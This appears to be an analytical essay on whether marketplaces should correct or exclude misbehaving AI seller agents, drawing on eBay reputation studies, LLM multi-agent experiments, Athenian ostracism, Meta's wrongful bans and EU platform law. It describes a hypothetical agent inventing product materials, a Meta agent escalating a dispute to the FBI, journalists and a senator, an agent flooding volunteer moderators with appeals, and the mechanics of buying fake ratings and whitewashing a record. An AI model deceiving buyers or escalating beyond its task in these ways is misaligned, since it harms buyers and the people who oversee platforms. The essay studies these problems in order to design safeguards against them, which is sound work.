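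In one test, the researchers programmed one agent to connect with a partner that had just cooperated and disconnect from one that had just cheated. The agents still didn't learn to cooperate. They soon settled into cheating each other, which earned them nothing. Being disconnected also earned them nothing, so exclusion did little to deter cheating.

Exclusion worked better when one agent always cooperated, because its partner then had something to lose. When this agent could disconnect in every round, it learned to connect 63% of the time after its partner cooperated and 40% of the time after its partner cheated. Cooperation declined partway through training but then recovered, whereas it collapsed when the agent had no option to disconnect.

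When one agent cooperated at first and then copied the other's last move, cooperation usually developed even if neither agent could disconnect. So exclusion was neither sufficient for cooperation nor always necessary, and it mainly protected cooperation that had developed for other reasons. The simulation had only two agents, so an excluded agent couldn't look for another partner, whereas S could.

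Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, studied groups that need everyone's help. Excluding an agent that refuses to help such a group can have the same result as the refusal, because either way the group loses a helper. In their simulation, 90 agents fought a series of increasingly strong enemies. An agent that hid instead of fighting faced less risk but left more work to the others. If an agent broke the group's agreements, the group could punish it by denying it new weapons, shields and potions for a number of levels.

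With no punishment, weapons that others would have used were wasted on agents that hid. With long punishments, too few agents had the equipment to fight. When every punishment had the same length, groups got furthest if exclusion lasted four levels. Exclusion therefore helped when it was neither too short nor too long.

Graduated punishments made finding the right length less important. An agent lost one level for its first offence, two for its second, and so on up to a maximum. Raising the maximum above five did no further harm, because agents could collect equipment between punishments. Fixed punishments of the best length worked about as well as graduated ones, but a group would have to know that length beforehand.

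This matters most for an agent that is hard to replace, such as the one that combines parcels for forty small sellers.

### Language models that vote each other out

Language model agents can discuss whom to remove before they vote, but irrelevant information can influence them. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of 9 to 25 agents running on models from several developers. In each round of one game, every agent voted to remove another and sent its vote with a short message to two agents of its choice. Removing an agent required about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeded if it shrank to a set size in time, regardless of which agents were left.

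When agents could see one another's model families, they formed voting blocs along those lines. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, the blocs matched the labels at 0.55 to 0.76 when the labels were true. When agents saw no labels, their blocs matched their actual models at only 0.02 to 0.08.

Shuffling the labels so that they no longer matched the models still gave scores of 0.55 to 0.69. The agents were therefore following the labels, not simply agreeing because they ran on the same model. Visible labels also made it harder to reach a decision, lowering the success rate in the removal game by 11% in groups of nine and by 39% in groups of twelve.

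No agent in this game had done anything wrong, so the agents had little besides the model labels to base their votes on. Evidence of a false listing might make the labels less important. But a marketplace would be taking a risk if it let sellers' agents vote on a disputed case, especially if 400 of them could see that they shared a model with the accused. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but keeping a record of the names in the system that coordinates them. The marketplace could then investigate whether a fault came from S's model without telling the voters which model it was.

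## Whether reputation scores make bad sellers improve or leave

Online marketplaces usually have buyers rate each seller after a purchase, rather than asking members to vote anyone out. Later buyers use the ratings to decide whom to trust. If buyers keep receiving plastic phone cases that agent S advertised as silicone, its reputation score will fall, and its sales will probably fall too.

S's operator can then repair S and try to win buyers back, or do nothing until S sells too little to be worth running. The first is correction and the second is exclusion, but no central authority chooses between them. Buyers put pressure on the operator without knowing whether the fault lies in the prompt, the data feed or the model. The operator is better placed to find out, and decides whether a repair is worthwhile.

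Economists distinguish two problems that ratings can reduce. One is moral hazard, where sellers who could behave well don't bother because buyers can't check on them. Ratings reduce it if these sellers improve. The other is adverse selection, where bad sellers take trade from good ones because buyers can't tell them apart. Ratings reduce it if the bad sellers sell less or leave.

### What a good record is worth

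Ratings put pressure on sellers only if buyers act on them. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested this with a vintage postcard dealer who was also one of the researchers. He had a net score of more than 2,000 positive ratings, with one negative. He paired similar lots and used a random device to choose which lot he would sell under his own name and which under one of seven new names with no record.

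Across 198 pairs of lots, 63% of those listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, though the true figure could plausibly be between about zero and 19%. The same man did all the work under every name, whereas earlier studies had compared different sellers, and sellers with better ratings may also write better descriptions or answer questions faster.

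The researchers then bought items from three of the new sellers and left them one or two negative ratings, saying the goods were in worse condition than advertised or not as described. In 35 more pairs, buyers paid these sellers no less than they paid new sellers with only positive ratings. This surprised the researchers, because earlier eBay data suggested that a negative rating was a useful warning. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5% of sales went badly if the seller already had one neutral or negative rating, compared with 0.7% if the seller had none.

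I think the buyers' indifference was reasonable, though. On a $13 lot, an extra 1.8% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of about 23 cents. The 35 pairs are too few to detect a price difference that small. Buyers of cheap phone cases may have just as little reason to study S's record, even if its false claims cost honest sellers a lot in total.

### After the first negative rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers and found that a seller's weekly sales grew by 5% a week before its first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller starting from 100 sales a week would reach 163 after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline.

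The postcard dealer gave good service under every name, and the researchers planted the negative ratings. Outside the experiment, a seller's first negative rating may be a sign of trouble that would have reduced sales anyway, such as taking more orders than the seller can ship. So the drop in sales after that rating doesn't show how much buyers reacted to the rating itself.

Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers' later negative ratings did much less damage to sales than the first and arrived 25% faster, possibly because sellers made less effort after losing a perfect record. If a second false claim harms S less than its first, a damaged score gives S's operator little reason to stop after one. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay.

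### Sellers who punished complaints

Until 2008, eBay sellers could rate their buyers, and many used this to retaliate for bad ratings. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that sellers responded to 37% of buyers' negative or neutral ratings with a negative or neutral rating of their own, compared with 0.04% of positive ratings. A bad rating could hurt a buyer who also sold on eBay, because eBay combined the ratings a user received as a buyer and as a seller into one score.

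In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. The two sides' ratings were much more closely correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Shared unhappiness over a failed sale wouldn't explain this difference. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, but about three days after a positive one.

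Fear of retaliation from sellers probably helped inflate the scores, since buyers could avoid it by leaving a positive rating or none at all. In May 2007, eBay added anonymous ratings of one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only their averages. A year later, eBay began allowing sellers to leave only positive ratings for buyers.

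Bolton and colleagues also considered hiding both ratings until neither side could react to the other's. They warned that this could discourage people from rating good sales, since they often do so to get a good rating back. After the 2008 change, the share of electronics purchases that buyers rated fell from 68% to 62%.

### Did bad sellers improve or lose trade?

The 2008 change made honest complaints safer, so two groups of researchers used it to study what bad sellers do when ratings become more accurate. They reached different conclusions.

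*Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) followed about 15,000 eBay users who were selling in May 2007. It measured their conduct with the anonymous star ratings, whose rules did not change in 2008. The average rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars, which was like moving from the 40th to the 60th percentile because ratings were so bunched together. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.09 stars, and those above it gained 0.03.

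Poorly rated sellers left eBay more often than others, but this was also true before the change, and Klein and colleagues found no significant increase afterwards. They concluded that sellers had mainly improved. In 470 negative comments from before the change, the most common complaint was poor communication (43%), which is fairly easy to fix. The next most common was that the item never arrived (38%), and some of those sellers may have been harder to reform.

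Hui and colleagues had eBay's own records of all electronics sales from July 2007 to July 2009. Negative ratings fell by half after the change, low star ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. To separate improvement from lost trade, they calculated how much each would have reduced bad sales alone. They illustrate this with a market of two sellers:

| | Seller 1's share of sales | Seller 1's bad sales | Seller 2's share of sales | Seller 2's bad sales | Bad sales overall |
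|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 10% | 60% | 5% | 7.0% |
| After | 20% | 10% | 80% | 1% | 2.8% |
| If only conduct had changed | 40% | 10% | 60% | 1% | 4.6% |
| If only shares had changed | 20% | 10% | 80% | 5% | 6.0% |

Bad sales fell by 4.2 percentage points. Better conduct alone would have removed 2.4 points, or 57% of the fall, which leaves 43% for the shift in trade. But the shift in trade alone would have removed only 1.0 point, or 24%. The two estimates of the shift's share differ because seller 2's improvement prevents more bad sales once seller 2 has more of the market.

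Hui and colleagues attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement on eBay to bad sellers losing trade or leaving, and the rest to better conduct. The estimate varied with the method and with how they measured bad sales.

Hui and colleagues give two reasons why Klein and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Klein and colleagues studied sellers who had been active for at least a year before the change, and experienced sellers are less likely to quit. Klein and colleagues also focused on exit, but a bad seller can lose most of its trade and still make an occasional sale. When Hui and colleagues applied their own method to Klein and colleagues' data, they attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to bad sellers losing trade.

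Klein and colleagues checked whether sellers became less active and found no sudden drop. But poorly rated sellers received gradually fewer ratings over the following months, while better-rated sellers did not. This is consistent with a slow loss of trade, so the two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Neither study had a comparison group, because eBay changed the rule for everyone at once, and Hui and colleagues acknowledge that other changes could explain part of the improvement.

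The more accurate ratings probably both improved bad sellers and reduced their trade. Hui and colleagues generally attributed a larger share of the overall improvement to lost trade when they looked at the first month than when they looked at three months, perhaps because buyers can switch sellers immediately while sellers need time to improve. The balance could be different for AI agents. S's operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes, so it may fix S sooner than a human seller would improve. But if opening a new account is even easier, the operator may prefer to abandon S's name.

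### Buying, cancelling and spending a record

Resnick and colleagues' second experiment also shows how easily someone can manufacture ratings. They created accounts with no history, bought a few lots of postcards and left whatever comments they needed. A rival could use the same method to give S bad ratings, and S's operator could use it to give S good ones.

Suppose 20 of S's 100 ratings are bad. S's operator could raise the score from 80% to 95% by using other accounts to buy 300 of S's $20 cases and give each a good rating. The operator gets its money back except for the marketplace's fee, which at 10% comes to $600. The marketplace could make this harder by counting only one rating per verified buyer and giving less weight to accounts that buy mostly from one operator.

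Sellers can also get bad ratings removed. eBay used to let a buyer and seller withdraw their ratings by agreement, so a seller could retaliate with a bad rating and then offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, argue that withdrawal rules meant to settle disputes can encourage this kind of strategic behaviour. If S's operator refunds a buyer, the marketplace should record the refund but keep the original complaint, because the false claim still happened.

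A seller can also build an honest record in order to exploit it in a single large fraud. If a good record raises S's prices by 8% and S sells 1,000 cases a month at $20, the record is worth about $1,600 a month. If S instead took $50,000 in orders and shipped nothing, it would gain as much as the record would earn it in 31 months. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. This is consistent with deliberate fraud, but also with failing businesses.

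A score therefore can't replace sales limits and held payments, particularly when a seller's orders suddenly jump.

### Suspension and reinstatement at Amazon

Amazon also uses central enforcement. When it suspends a seller, it often asks for a plan of action before it will reinstate the account. The seller has to explain what caused the problem, what they have done about it and how they will prevent it from happening again.

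These are sensible questions, but a written plan is weak evidence of a repair, because a language model can produce a convincing one in seconds even if nobody has changed S's prompt. The marketplace should use the plan mainly to decide what to test. For example, if the operator blames a faulty data feed, the marketplace can check how S handles products with missing materials information.

A plan of action also suits guilty sellers better than innocent ones, who have nothing to correct and may feel pressure to confess to something. The Verge reported in 2018 on a seller of rifle scopes who found 16 suspicious five-star reviews and reported them to Amazon, which suspended him two weeks later for manipulating reviews. Someone had apparently framed him. Rules against bought reviews can give competitors another way to get a seller suspended, so the marketplace should find out who paid for the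 reviews before it punishes the seller they favour.

### Reputation among language-model agents

Language-model agents can also rate each other. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) tested this with 20 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Some agents favored the group's interests and others their own. After each encounter, an agent described its partner's reputation in words and scored it from −1 to 1. It also updated its view of its own reputation, decided whether to deal with the partner again, and could gossip about the partner to others.

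The agents played three games. In the first, each of two agents could cooperate or cheat. In the second, agents chose whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme that benefited everyone. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could break its promise about how to divide the proceeds. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

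| What agents could use | Cooperate or cheat | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations clearly mattered more than gossip. It is harder to tell whether bad agents improved or just lost their partners. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off agents with bad reputations, and an agent that nobody deals with can't do much harm. Unlike Hui and colleagues, who studied eBay, Ren and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

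The agents also had to keep writing down how others saw them, which may have reminded them to behave. S would not get that reminder from a score on a web page unless its operator put the score in its prompt. The experiment also did not test what happens when agents can buy ratings or return under new names.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, but the Ju/'hoansi criticised people far more often than they praised them. If buyers' agents are as generous as the agents in this game, they could inflate S's score even if they don't fear retaliation. The marketplace could instead ask them specific questions, such as whether the packaging shows that the case is silicone.

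Developers have also begun to build public registries for agents' ratings. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a numbered identity and lets clients post feedback about it. The owner can transfer the identity or change its description, so a good record can end up attached to a different agent from the one that earned it.

### When the model changes but the name stays

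S's operator can replace the model behind S without changing its name, prompt or account, so S can change overnight in a way that a human seller rarely does. Leibo and colleagues focus on the lasting agent rather than the model underneath, because others need something stable to hold responsible. This makes sense for deciding who owes a refund, but the model also matters for predicting whether the next listing will be honest.

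Suppose 980 of S's 1,000 ratings from before its model changed are good, but only 30 of the first 40 afterwards are. If the marketplace counts all ratings equally, S's score falls only from 98% to 97.1%, even though a quarter of its recent buyers were unhappy.

The marketplace could instead give each old rating a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = (*w* × old good ratings + new good ratings) / (*w* × all old ratings + all new ratings)

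With *w* = 0.02, the 1,000 old ratings count as much as 20 new ones, and the score is (19.6 + 30) / (20 + 40), or 82.7%. The same formula helps an operator that has fixed a bad agent. Suppose only 600 of the 1,000 old ratings were good, but all 40 ratings since the repair are:

| Weight on old ratings | Score if S got worse | Score if S got better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 61.5% |
| 0.1 | 91.4% | 71.4% |
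| 0.02 | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| 0 | 75.0% | 100% |

If old ratings count in full, the repaired agent's score takes a long time to recover, so its operator has less reason to repair it. If they don't count at all, S's score depends on only 40 sales. The right weight for old ratings depends on how much the change affected S's behaviour. If the marketplace runs the old and new versions on past product records and they write nearly identical listings, most of the old ratings still apply.

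The marketplace also has to know that the model changed, but operators may not report it, and a developer may update a model without changing its name. A sudden shift in ratings can reveal the change. At its old rate of 2%, S should have received about one bad rating out of 40, so receiving ten is a strong sign that something has changed.

Discounting also gives operators a new way to escape a bad record. They could make a trivial update every month and ask for a fresh start each time, which would be whitewashing without a change of name. To prevent this, the marketplace could discount good ratings after any change of model, but discount bad ones only after the new version has passed a test.

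## How the power to exclude is abused, and the safeguards against it

Anyone who can get an agent removed can misuse that power. A competitor can frame an honest seller, as apparently happened on Amazon, and in the simulated town a dishonest host upheld every false report it filed. The ancient Athenians voted people out without accusing them of anything, but they also limited the harm a bad vote could do.

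### Voting without a charge in Athens

Every year for much of the fifth century BC, the Athenian assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism, without naming any candidates. If the assembly agreed, citizens met again two months later, and each handed in a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, with a name scratched on it. The man with the most votes had ten days to leave the city and had to stay away for ten years.

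An Athenian ostracism, a vote to exile one man, had to reach 6,000 votes, but ancient writers disagree about what that meant. Plutarch wrote that citizens had to cast at least 6,000 votes in total, while according to a fragment of the historian Philochorus, 6,000 had to be against one man. Historians generally prefer Plutarch's version, under which a man could be exiled with 1,501 votes if exactly 6,000 citizens voted and split almost evenly between four men.

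A man ostracised in ancient Athens faced no charge and had no chance to defend himself. In one of Plutarch's stories, an illiterate voter who does not recognise the politician Aristides asks him to write "Aristides" on the piece of broken pottery that serves as his ballot. The voter's only complaint is that he is tired of hearing people call Aristides "the Just".

Some votes in Athenian ostracisms may have been organised. Archaeologists found about 190 sherds in a well near the Acropolis, all naming the politician Themistocles and apparently written by only fourteen people. His opponents may have prepared them to hand out, which wouldn't prove fraud, or a trader may have made them to sell to voters who couldn't write or didn't want to bother. AI agents make this kind of campaign much easier. One operator with 190 accounts could file 190 differently worded complaints about agent S within seconds,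 so the marketplace shouldn't treat the number of complaints as evidence of guilt unless it knows who sent them.

The last known victim of Athenian ostracism was Hyperbolus, in about 417 BC. According to Plutarch, he urged the Athenians to ostracise one of his two main rivals, Nicias and Alcibiades, but the two combined their supporters and had him ostracised instead. The assembly still voted each year on whether to hold an ostracism, but never held another. Plutarch thought the result had disgusted people. Another explanation is that Athenians had begun to prosecute politicians in the regular courts, which could deal with more than one a year.

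Despite these faults, ostracism was mild. The exile kept his property, could live on its income abroad, and came home with his full rights. The assembly could also recall him early, as it did with Aristides before the Persian invasion of 480 BC. The historian Sara Forsdyke argues in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* (2005) that this mildness was a large part of ostracism's purpose. Before the democracy, aristocratic factions had repeatedly driven each other out by force. Ostracism let ordinary citizens decide, and limited the exile to one man for a fixed term.

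Ancient writers name only about a dozen victims in seventy years, which fits this reading, though nobody can know how many men the factions would have expelled otherwise. Still, Athens shows that a group can limit the damage from a bad decision even if it can't prevent one. The two-month wait gave people time to calm down, but it also gave a faction time to write names on sherds.

### What Syracuse lost

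Syracuse, a Greek city in Sicily, copied the practice after a failed coup in 454 BC. Its citizens wrote names on olive leaves, so historians call it petalism, from the Greek word for leaf. Exile lasted only five years, but there was no minimum number of votes, so every petalism exiled someone.

The historian Diodorus Siculus, who wrote about four centuries later, is the only source for what followed. Rich and respected citizens withdrew from public affairs because they feared exile. Less capable men took over, conflict between factions grew, and the Syracusans soon abolished the practice.

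A marketplace that bans sellers unpredictably could have the same problem. Suppose every seller has a 2% chance of a wrongful ban each year. The expected annual cost is $1,000 for an established seller who would lose $50,000 in trade, but only ten cents for a cheat with a throwaway account worth $5. Established sellers therefore have a much stronger reason to move to another marketplace, and if they did, cheats would make up a larger share of the sellers who remained.

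### Punishing the whole household

In Japanese villages of the Edo period (1603–1868), residents who broke local rules usually paid a fine. For more serious offences, the other villagers could cut ties with the offender's whole household, a practice called *murahachibu*. They might also bar the household from communal land, and in some places they tied its door shut with bamboo.

The practice continued after the period ended, and villagers could use it to punish people for doing the right thing. In 1952, a high school girl in Ueno, in Shizuoka Prefecture, reported village-wide election fraud, and her neighbours shunned her and her family. Japanese courts have since ordered people who organised such shunning to pay damages.

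In Bali, village councils can order the community to shun a person or an entire family, a punishment called *kasepekang*. It is their heaviest penalty because Balinese religious and family life depends on the ancestral village. Customary law has become more important in Indonesia since 1998, so the councils' power over families has probably grown, while courts in Japan were restricting the equivalent practice there.

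Punishing a whole household for one member's offense pressures relatives to control the offender, but it also harms relatives who did nothing. A marketplace makes the same trade-off when it removes all twelve of an operator's AI sellers because one of them, S, misbehaved. Each of the other eleven should get its own hearing if it doesn't share S's prompt and wouldn't take over S's stock.

Some ancient Greek cities expelled people because they believed it would purify the city, not to punish an offence. During a famine or plague, or at a yearly festival, they drove out a *pharmakos*, often a slave, a disabled person or a criminal. A marketplace could similarly ban one notorious seller after bad publicity to reassure buyers. If a supplier's data feed had caused the false listings, they would continue.

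### Wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram

Many wrongful bans on today's platforms probably involve no malice. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

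Meta banned Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of her accounts. She sent the company her identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta's employees, but nothing worked until *The New York Times* intervened.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta said its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned the five accounts a newspaper asked about.

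A successful appeal doesn't help for long if the platform doesn't fix the cause of the mistake. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Lawyer Named Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reports that Meta disabled an Indiana lawyer's business page five times in eight years for supposedly impersonating its chief executive, although he had proved that Mark Zuckerberg was his real name. Meta needed to correct its own software to stop this from recurring.

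A newer kind of mistake involves AI agents. Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, gave Meta's Muse agent access to his company's Facebook pages, where it posted AI-generated videos. Koebler (2026) reports in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* that Meta's moderation system misidentified the agent as a hacker and disabled the pages. Thomas, who does all his marketing through Facebook ads, says new enquiries stopped.

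Thomas's agent then contacted lawyers, journalists, regulators, the FBI and the office of Senator Tim Scott. After Scott's office got involved, a Meta employee contacted Thomas, and he soon got his pages back. On 16 November 2026, he sued Meta for $75,000, claiming at least $25,000 in lost work. Thomas says the agent handled the whole case.

The suit may well fail, but the case shows that Meta couldn't tell an agent it had made from an intruder, even though it also ran the platform and the moderation system. An independent marketplace would have even less information about an agent like S.

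### When most of the banned agents are innocent

A platform can ban more innocent agents than guilty ones even with a detector that seems accurate. Suppose that 1% of a platform's 100,000 agents are guilty of some offence. The detector flags 95% of the guilty agents and 2% of the innocent ones. If the platform bans every agent it flags, it removes:

- Guilty agents: 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 950
- Innocent agents: 100,000 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 1,980

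About two thirds of the banned agents have done nothing wrong. The 2% error rate is small, but it applies to 99 times as many agents as the 95% detection rate does. In general, the guilty share of the banned agents is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *e*)

where *b* is the share of all agents that are guilty, *d* is the share of guilty agents that the detector flags, and *e* is the share of innocent agents that it flags.

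Even if the platform caught every guilty agent, most of the agents it removed would still be innocent, with 1,980 innocent agents removed alongside 1,000 guilty ones. To make the guilty a majority, it would have to reduce its false positive rate from 2% to below about 0.96%. An improvement like the one Meta reports wouldn't be enough, because if the detector wrongly flagged 13% fewer innocent agents, the platform would still ban about 1,720 of them.

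A second look at each flag helps much more. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. Half of the agents that the platform then bans appeal, and the appeal succeeds for 80% of the innocent ones and 10% of the guilty ones:

| Procedure | Guilty agents removed | Innocent agents removed | Guilty share of those removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every flagged agent | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
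| Ban only after a review | 855 | 198 | 81% |
| Review, then allow appeals | 812 | 119 | 87% |

These figures depend on the reviewer making different mistakes from the detector. If the reviewer runs on the same model, or just reads the detector's conclusion and agrees with it, it might confirm 90% of the false flags too. The platform would then ban 1,782 innocent agents.

The platform could also run the detector only on agents that someone has complained about. If 30% of those agents were guilty, about 95% of the agents it flagged would be guilty, with no change to the detector. But this works only if most complaints are honest.

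### What each safeguard costs

Reviewing 2,930 flags at 15 minutes each takes about 730 hours, which costs about $29,000 at $40 an hour. If each of the 1,980 wrongly flagged agents earns $50 a day, a week offline without a review costs their operators $693,000 together.

The platform pays for the review, though, while the operators lose the sales, so it has a reason to review less than it should, especially if operators have no other platform to move to. The platform would have a better incentive if it had to compensate operators for wrongful suspensions, which is roughly what Thomas wants from Meta.

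**Stated reasons** let an operator find the fault or contest the facts, and they cost little to automate. But cheats can use them to learn how to avoid detection. The marketplace can reduce this risk by disclosing the evidence of the offence without explaining why its software checked S. Many users get less than that. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* quotes complaints from people who never received any explanation.

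**Prior warning** gives an operator time to fix the problem, but the harm can continue meanwhile. If S posts 500 listings a day and 3% are false, a 30-day warning allows 450 more false listings. The marketplace can prevent most of these by locking the material field for those 30 days while S keeps selling.

Some offences are too serious for a warning. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered such an offence in its first case about an account ban. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after its holder posted images of a bullseye over a journalist's face. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for not reviewing the threats quickly. The delay left the journalist in danger. The Board thought that faster action could also have given the account holder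 more opportunities to change his behaviour, so procedural safeguards and speed don't always conflict.

**Time limits** restrict how long a mistake can do harm. The Board noted that Meta had no option between a permanent ban and its ordinary strike system, and suggested a long but temporary suspension for cases with mitigating factors. When a suspension ends, the marketplace should have to offer S a test rather than readmit it automatically. When a quarantine ends, the marketplace should have to either show that S broke a rule or let S resume trading with low sales limits. The drawback is that some guilty agents will get back in because the marketplace ran out of time.

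**Independent review** matters most when the platform has something to gain. If the marketplace sells its own phone cases, each phone-case seller it removes is a competitor. It could have someone outside its retail business review the decision, without telling the reviewer who the seller is. In the example above, review also lets 95 guilty agents stay, so it suits offences that do limited damage while the marketplace gathers better evidence.

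**Appeals** catch mistakes that only the accused can explain, such as a hacked account or an incorrect product record. They require a different reviewer. In the example, they take about 130 more hours and let 79 innocent agents return, along with 43 guilty ones. After a successful appeal, the platform should restore the seller's record and search ranking as well as its login. It should also check why its software made the mistake, or the same seller may soon need to appeal again.

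### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws require some of these safeguards. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024. The older Platform-to-Business Regulation (P2B) protects businesses that sell to consumers through a platform.

| Rule | What the platform has to do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Give reasons for removing content or suspending an account, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision | Covers action against illegal content or content that breaks the platform's terms |
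| DSA, Article 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automated means alone | Exempts small platforms |
| DSA, Article 23 | Suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable time; do the same with complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones | Does not cover bans for other offences |
| P2B, Article 4 | Give reasons for restricting or suspending a seller, 30 days' notice before ending its access altogether, and a chance to clarify the facts | No notice period for a seller that has repeatedly broken the terms |

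The marketplace can therefore suspend S on the day it confirms a false claim, as long as it gives reasons. It has to wait 30 days only if it wants to end the operator's access entirely and the operator has not broken the terms repeatedly.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of P2B as part of a package of changes to digital law, arguing that the DSA had made much of it redundant. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the proposal had not yet reached negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its announcement *Digital rulebook* (2026). Even the Commission's version would keep Article 4 until the end of 2032, so sellers can still rely on it for now.

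Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands want to keep more of the law. Their informal negotiating document, *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, argues that sellers need notice so that they can challenge a termination before it takes effect. It also notes that P2B's complaint system covers technical problems, which the DSA's does not. The four governments also want to keep the rule that a platform must disclose when it favours its own products over other sellers'. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, appears to partly meet these demands, because its list of provisions to delete does not include that rule or Article 4.

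Neither law was written with AI agents in mind, but their definitions probably cover most operators. The DSA protects any person or company that uses a platform, and P2B protects businesses that offer goods or services to consumers. If S's operator is an EU company that sells phone cases to EU consumers, it should qualify under both, whether a person or an AI agent writes its listings. S has no rights of its own under either law, because it is neither a person nor a company.

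The protection is weaker for other kinds of agents. Someone whose agent only shops for them is not a business user, so P2B doesn't cover them. The DSA's rules on reasons and complaints apply when a platform objects to what a user posted. A platform that blocks an agent for looking like a hacker, as Meta did with Thomas's, could argue that it objected to how someone used the account rather than to a post. Thomas is also outside the EU, so these rules don't protect him.

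Legal rights also don't guarantee good practice. Hanson lives in Portugal, so Article 20 should have entitled her to a decision that didn't rely on automation alone. It seemed to her that software rejected her appeal without human involvement. If so, Meta's process is hard to reconcile with that rule.

### Appeals written by agents

Appeal systems depend on most people rarely using them. Writing an appeal takes time, and many people give up after the first rejection. An AI agent can write an appeal in seconds and keep appealing after each rejection.

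If a fifth of the 2,930 flagged agents in the earlier example appeal once, and each appeal takes 15 minutes to read, the platform needs about 150 hours. If every agent appeals four times, it needs 2,930 hours. Automating the replies would bring back the problem that Meta's users complain about, and could also create a security risk. Constantin reports that in May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

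Small communities may find this harder still. In September, jaz (2026), a moderator of Toot Wales, a server on the social network Mastodon, complained of "being rules-lawyered" by an AI agent that had tried to create an account. The agent appealed its suspension, arguing that it had done none of the things the server's policy prohibited, and also emailed the help line. Its argument may have been valid if the policy listed only those activities, but a volunteer still had to deal with the appeal and the email.

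Agents can also make appeals fairer by helping operators who don't know the rules or write poorly in the platform's language. A ban on agent-written appeals would therefore be a mistake, and hard to enforce. The marketplace should instead limit the number of appeals. It could allow one per decision, require the operator to confirm it, and accept another only with new evidence. A short form with the product record and the disputed listing would be quicker to check than a ten-page legal argument.

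A deposit that the operator loses after a baseless appeal would discourage abuse, but the DSA requires platforms to handle complaints for free. In the EU, a marketplace would have to rely on Article 23, which lets it warn an operator and then stop processing its complaints for a time. It should use this power carefully, because an operator with twelve sellers could lose the chance to contest a wrongful ban on one of them after its agent filed too many appeals for another.

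Thomas's case shows that badly run appeals also give operators good reason to let their agents contact many outside parties. He got his pages back after his agent had contacted everyone from the Better Business Bureau to the White House. Koebler heard about the case because the agent emailed him four times, and three of those emails went to his spam folder.

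## Choosing between correction and exclusion

Suppose the marketplace has confirmed that agent S invented a material, and S's operator has lost its appeal. The marketplace can require a repair and let S keep selling, or it can remove S. There are good arguments for both policies, but their strength depends a lot on what S sells and who could replace it.

### Why correct first

A mistaken correction is easier to undo than a mistaken ban. If S was innocent, an unnecessary check on its listings does little lasting damage, while a ban can drive away the operator's customers. But if S is guilty and the correction fails, the harm falls on buyers and may not be reversible. A buyer who receives a plastic phone case can get a refund, but if S sold chargers with invented safety certificates, a refund would not help a buyer whose charger burned down their house.

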